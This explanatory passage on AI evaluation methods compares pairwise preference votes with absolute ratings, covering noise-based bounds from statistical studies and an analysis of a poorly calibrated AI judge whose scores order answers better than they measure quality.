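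If people voted by scoring both items and picking the higher one, votes couldn't contain more information than the scores. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct votes and votes derived from ratings have the same probabilities for each pair of items. Their test doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry model or any other pattern in the votes, but it needs more than one vote per pair from each source. They found a statistically significant difference on crowdsourced data. This is evidence that people judge differently in the two formats, but it doesn't show which format is more accurate, and different vote shares can still produce the same ranking.

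### How much less noise is enough?

Shah and colleagues give a mathematical condition for when comparing beats scoring. They assume that a score is an item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that a vote depends on the true difference in quality plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. If $n$ scores are spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is

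$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For $n$ votes spread evenly over all pairs, the best method's worst-case error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise and never exceeds one quarter. Given enough data, the choice between the methods therefore depends on the noise and the spread of quality, but not on the number of judgments or items.

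Votes are certain to be the better choice if $\sigma_c^2$ exceeds $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2$. Even with the largest possible $\kappa$, this requires scores to be about nine times as noisy as votes. The bounds are too far apart to settle most realistic cases. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers to estimate the noise.

Under the same noise assumptions, if raters judge $n$ pairs of answers from two closely matched models, the estimated gap between the models has a variance of $2\sigma_c^2/n$ with ratings and about $(\pi/2)\sigma_o^2/n$ with votes. A vote derived from two ratings contains the noise of both, so $\sigma_o^2=2\sigma_c^2$, and derived votes need about 57% more pairs than the ratings themselves for the same precision. Direct votes are more precise than ratings only if comparing the answers makes $\sigma_o^2$ more than 36% smaller than $2\sigma_c^2$.

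More data reduces random noise but doesn't recover how strong each preference was. In the ten-prompt example, B's average rating is half a point higher than A's. If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about 212 prompts of the same kind for B's lead to reach two standard errors. With votes alone, if voters rarely make mistakes, more data only makes A's win more certain.

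### AI judges with poorly calibrated scores

AI judges may order answers reasonably well even when the sizes of their scores mean little. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) analysed the scores, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave to 480 answers to Arena prompts. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.39, and 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85. Giving every answer the average reference score would have been slightly more accurate than using GPT-4.1-nano's scores.

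When the judge scored two answers differently, their order matched the reference 73.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowers this to 64.1%, which implies that the judge gave equal scores in about 40% of the pairs. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

This isn't evidence that votes contain more information, because Sood derived the votes from the same scores. Most of the pairs also compared answers to different prompts, whereas a leaderboard compares answers to the same prompt. A smaller test compared answers to the same prompt, and the judge was right on 22 of the 26 pairs it didn't call a tie. It was right on all 18 pairs that included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, but on only four of the other eight.

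Sood proposes using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often an answer that leads by a given amount in the judge's scores is actually better. In this sample, an answer with a lead of 0.1 had about a 60% chance of being better, so it would count as 0.6 of a win. Averaging these chances over many prompts estimates the true win rate without assuming that the judge's scores are well calibrated. The same labels could correct the scores, so poor calibration alone is not a reason to switch to votes.

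Sood accepts that win rates are not enough when an evaluator needs an absolute safety threshold or has to weigh costs against benefits.
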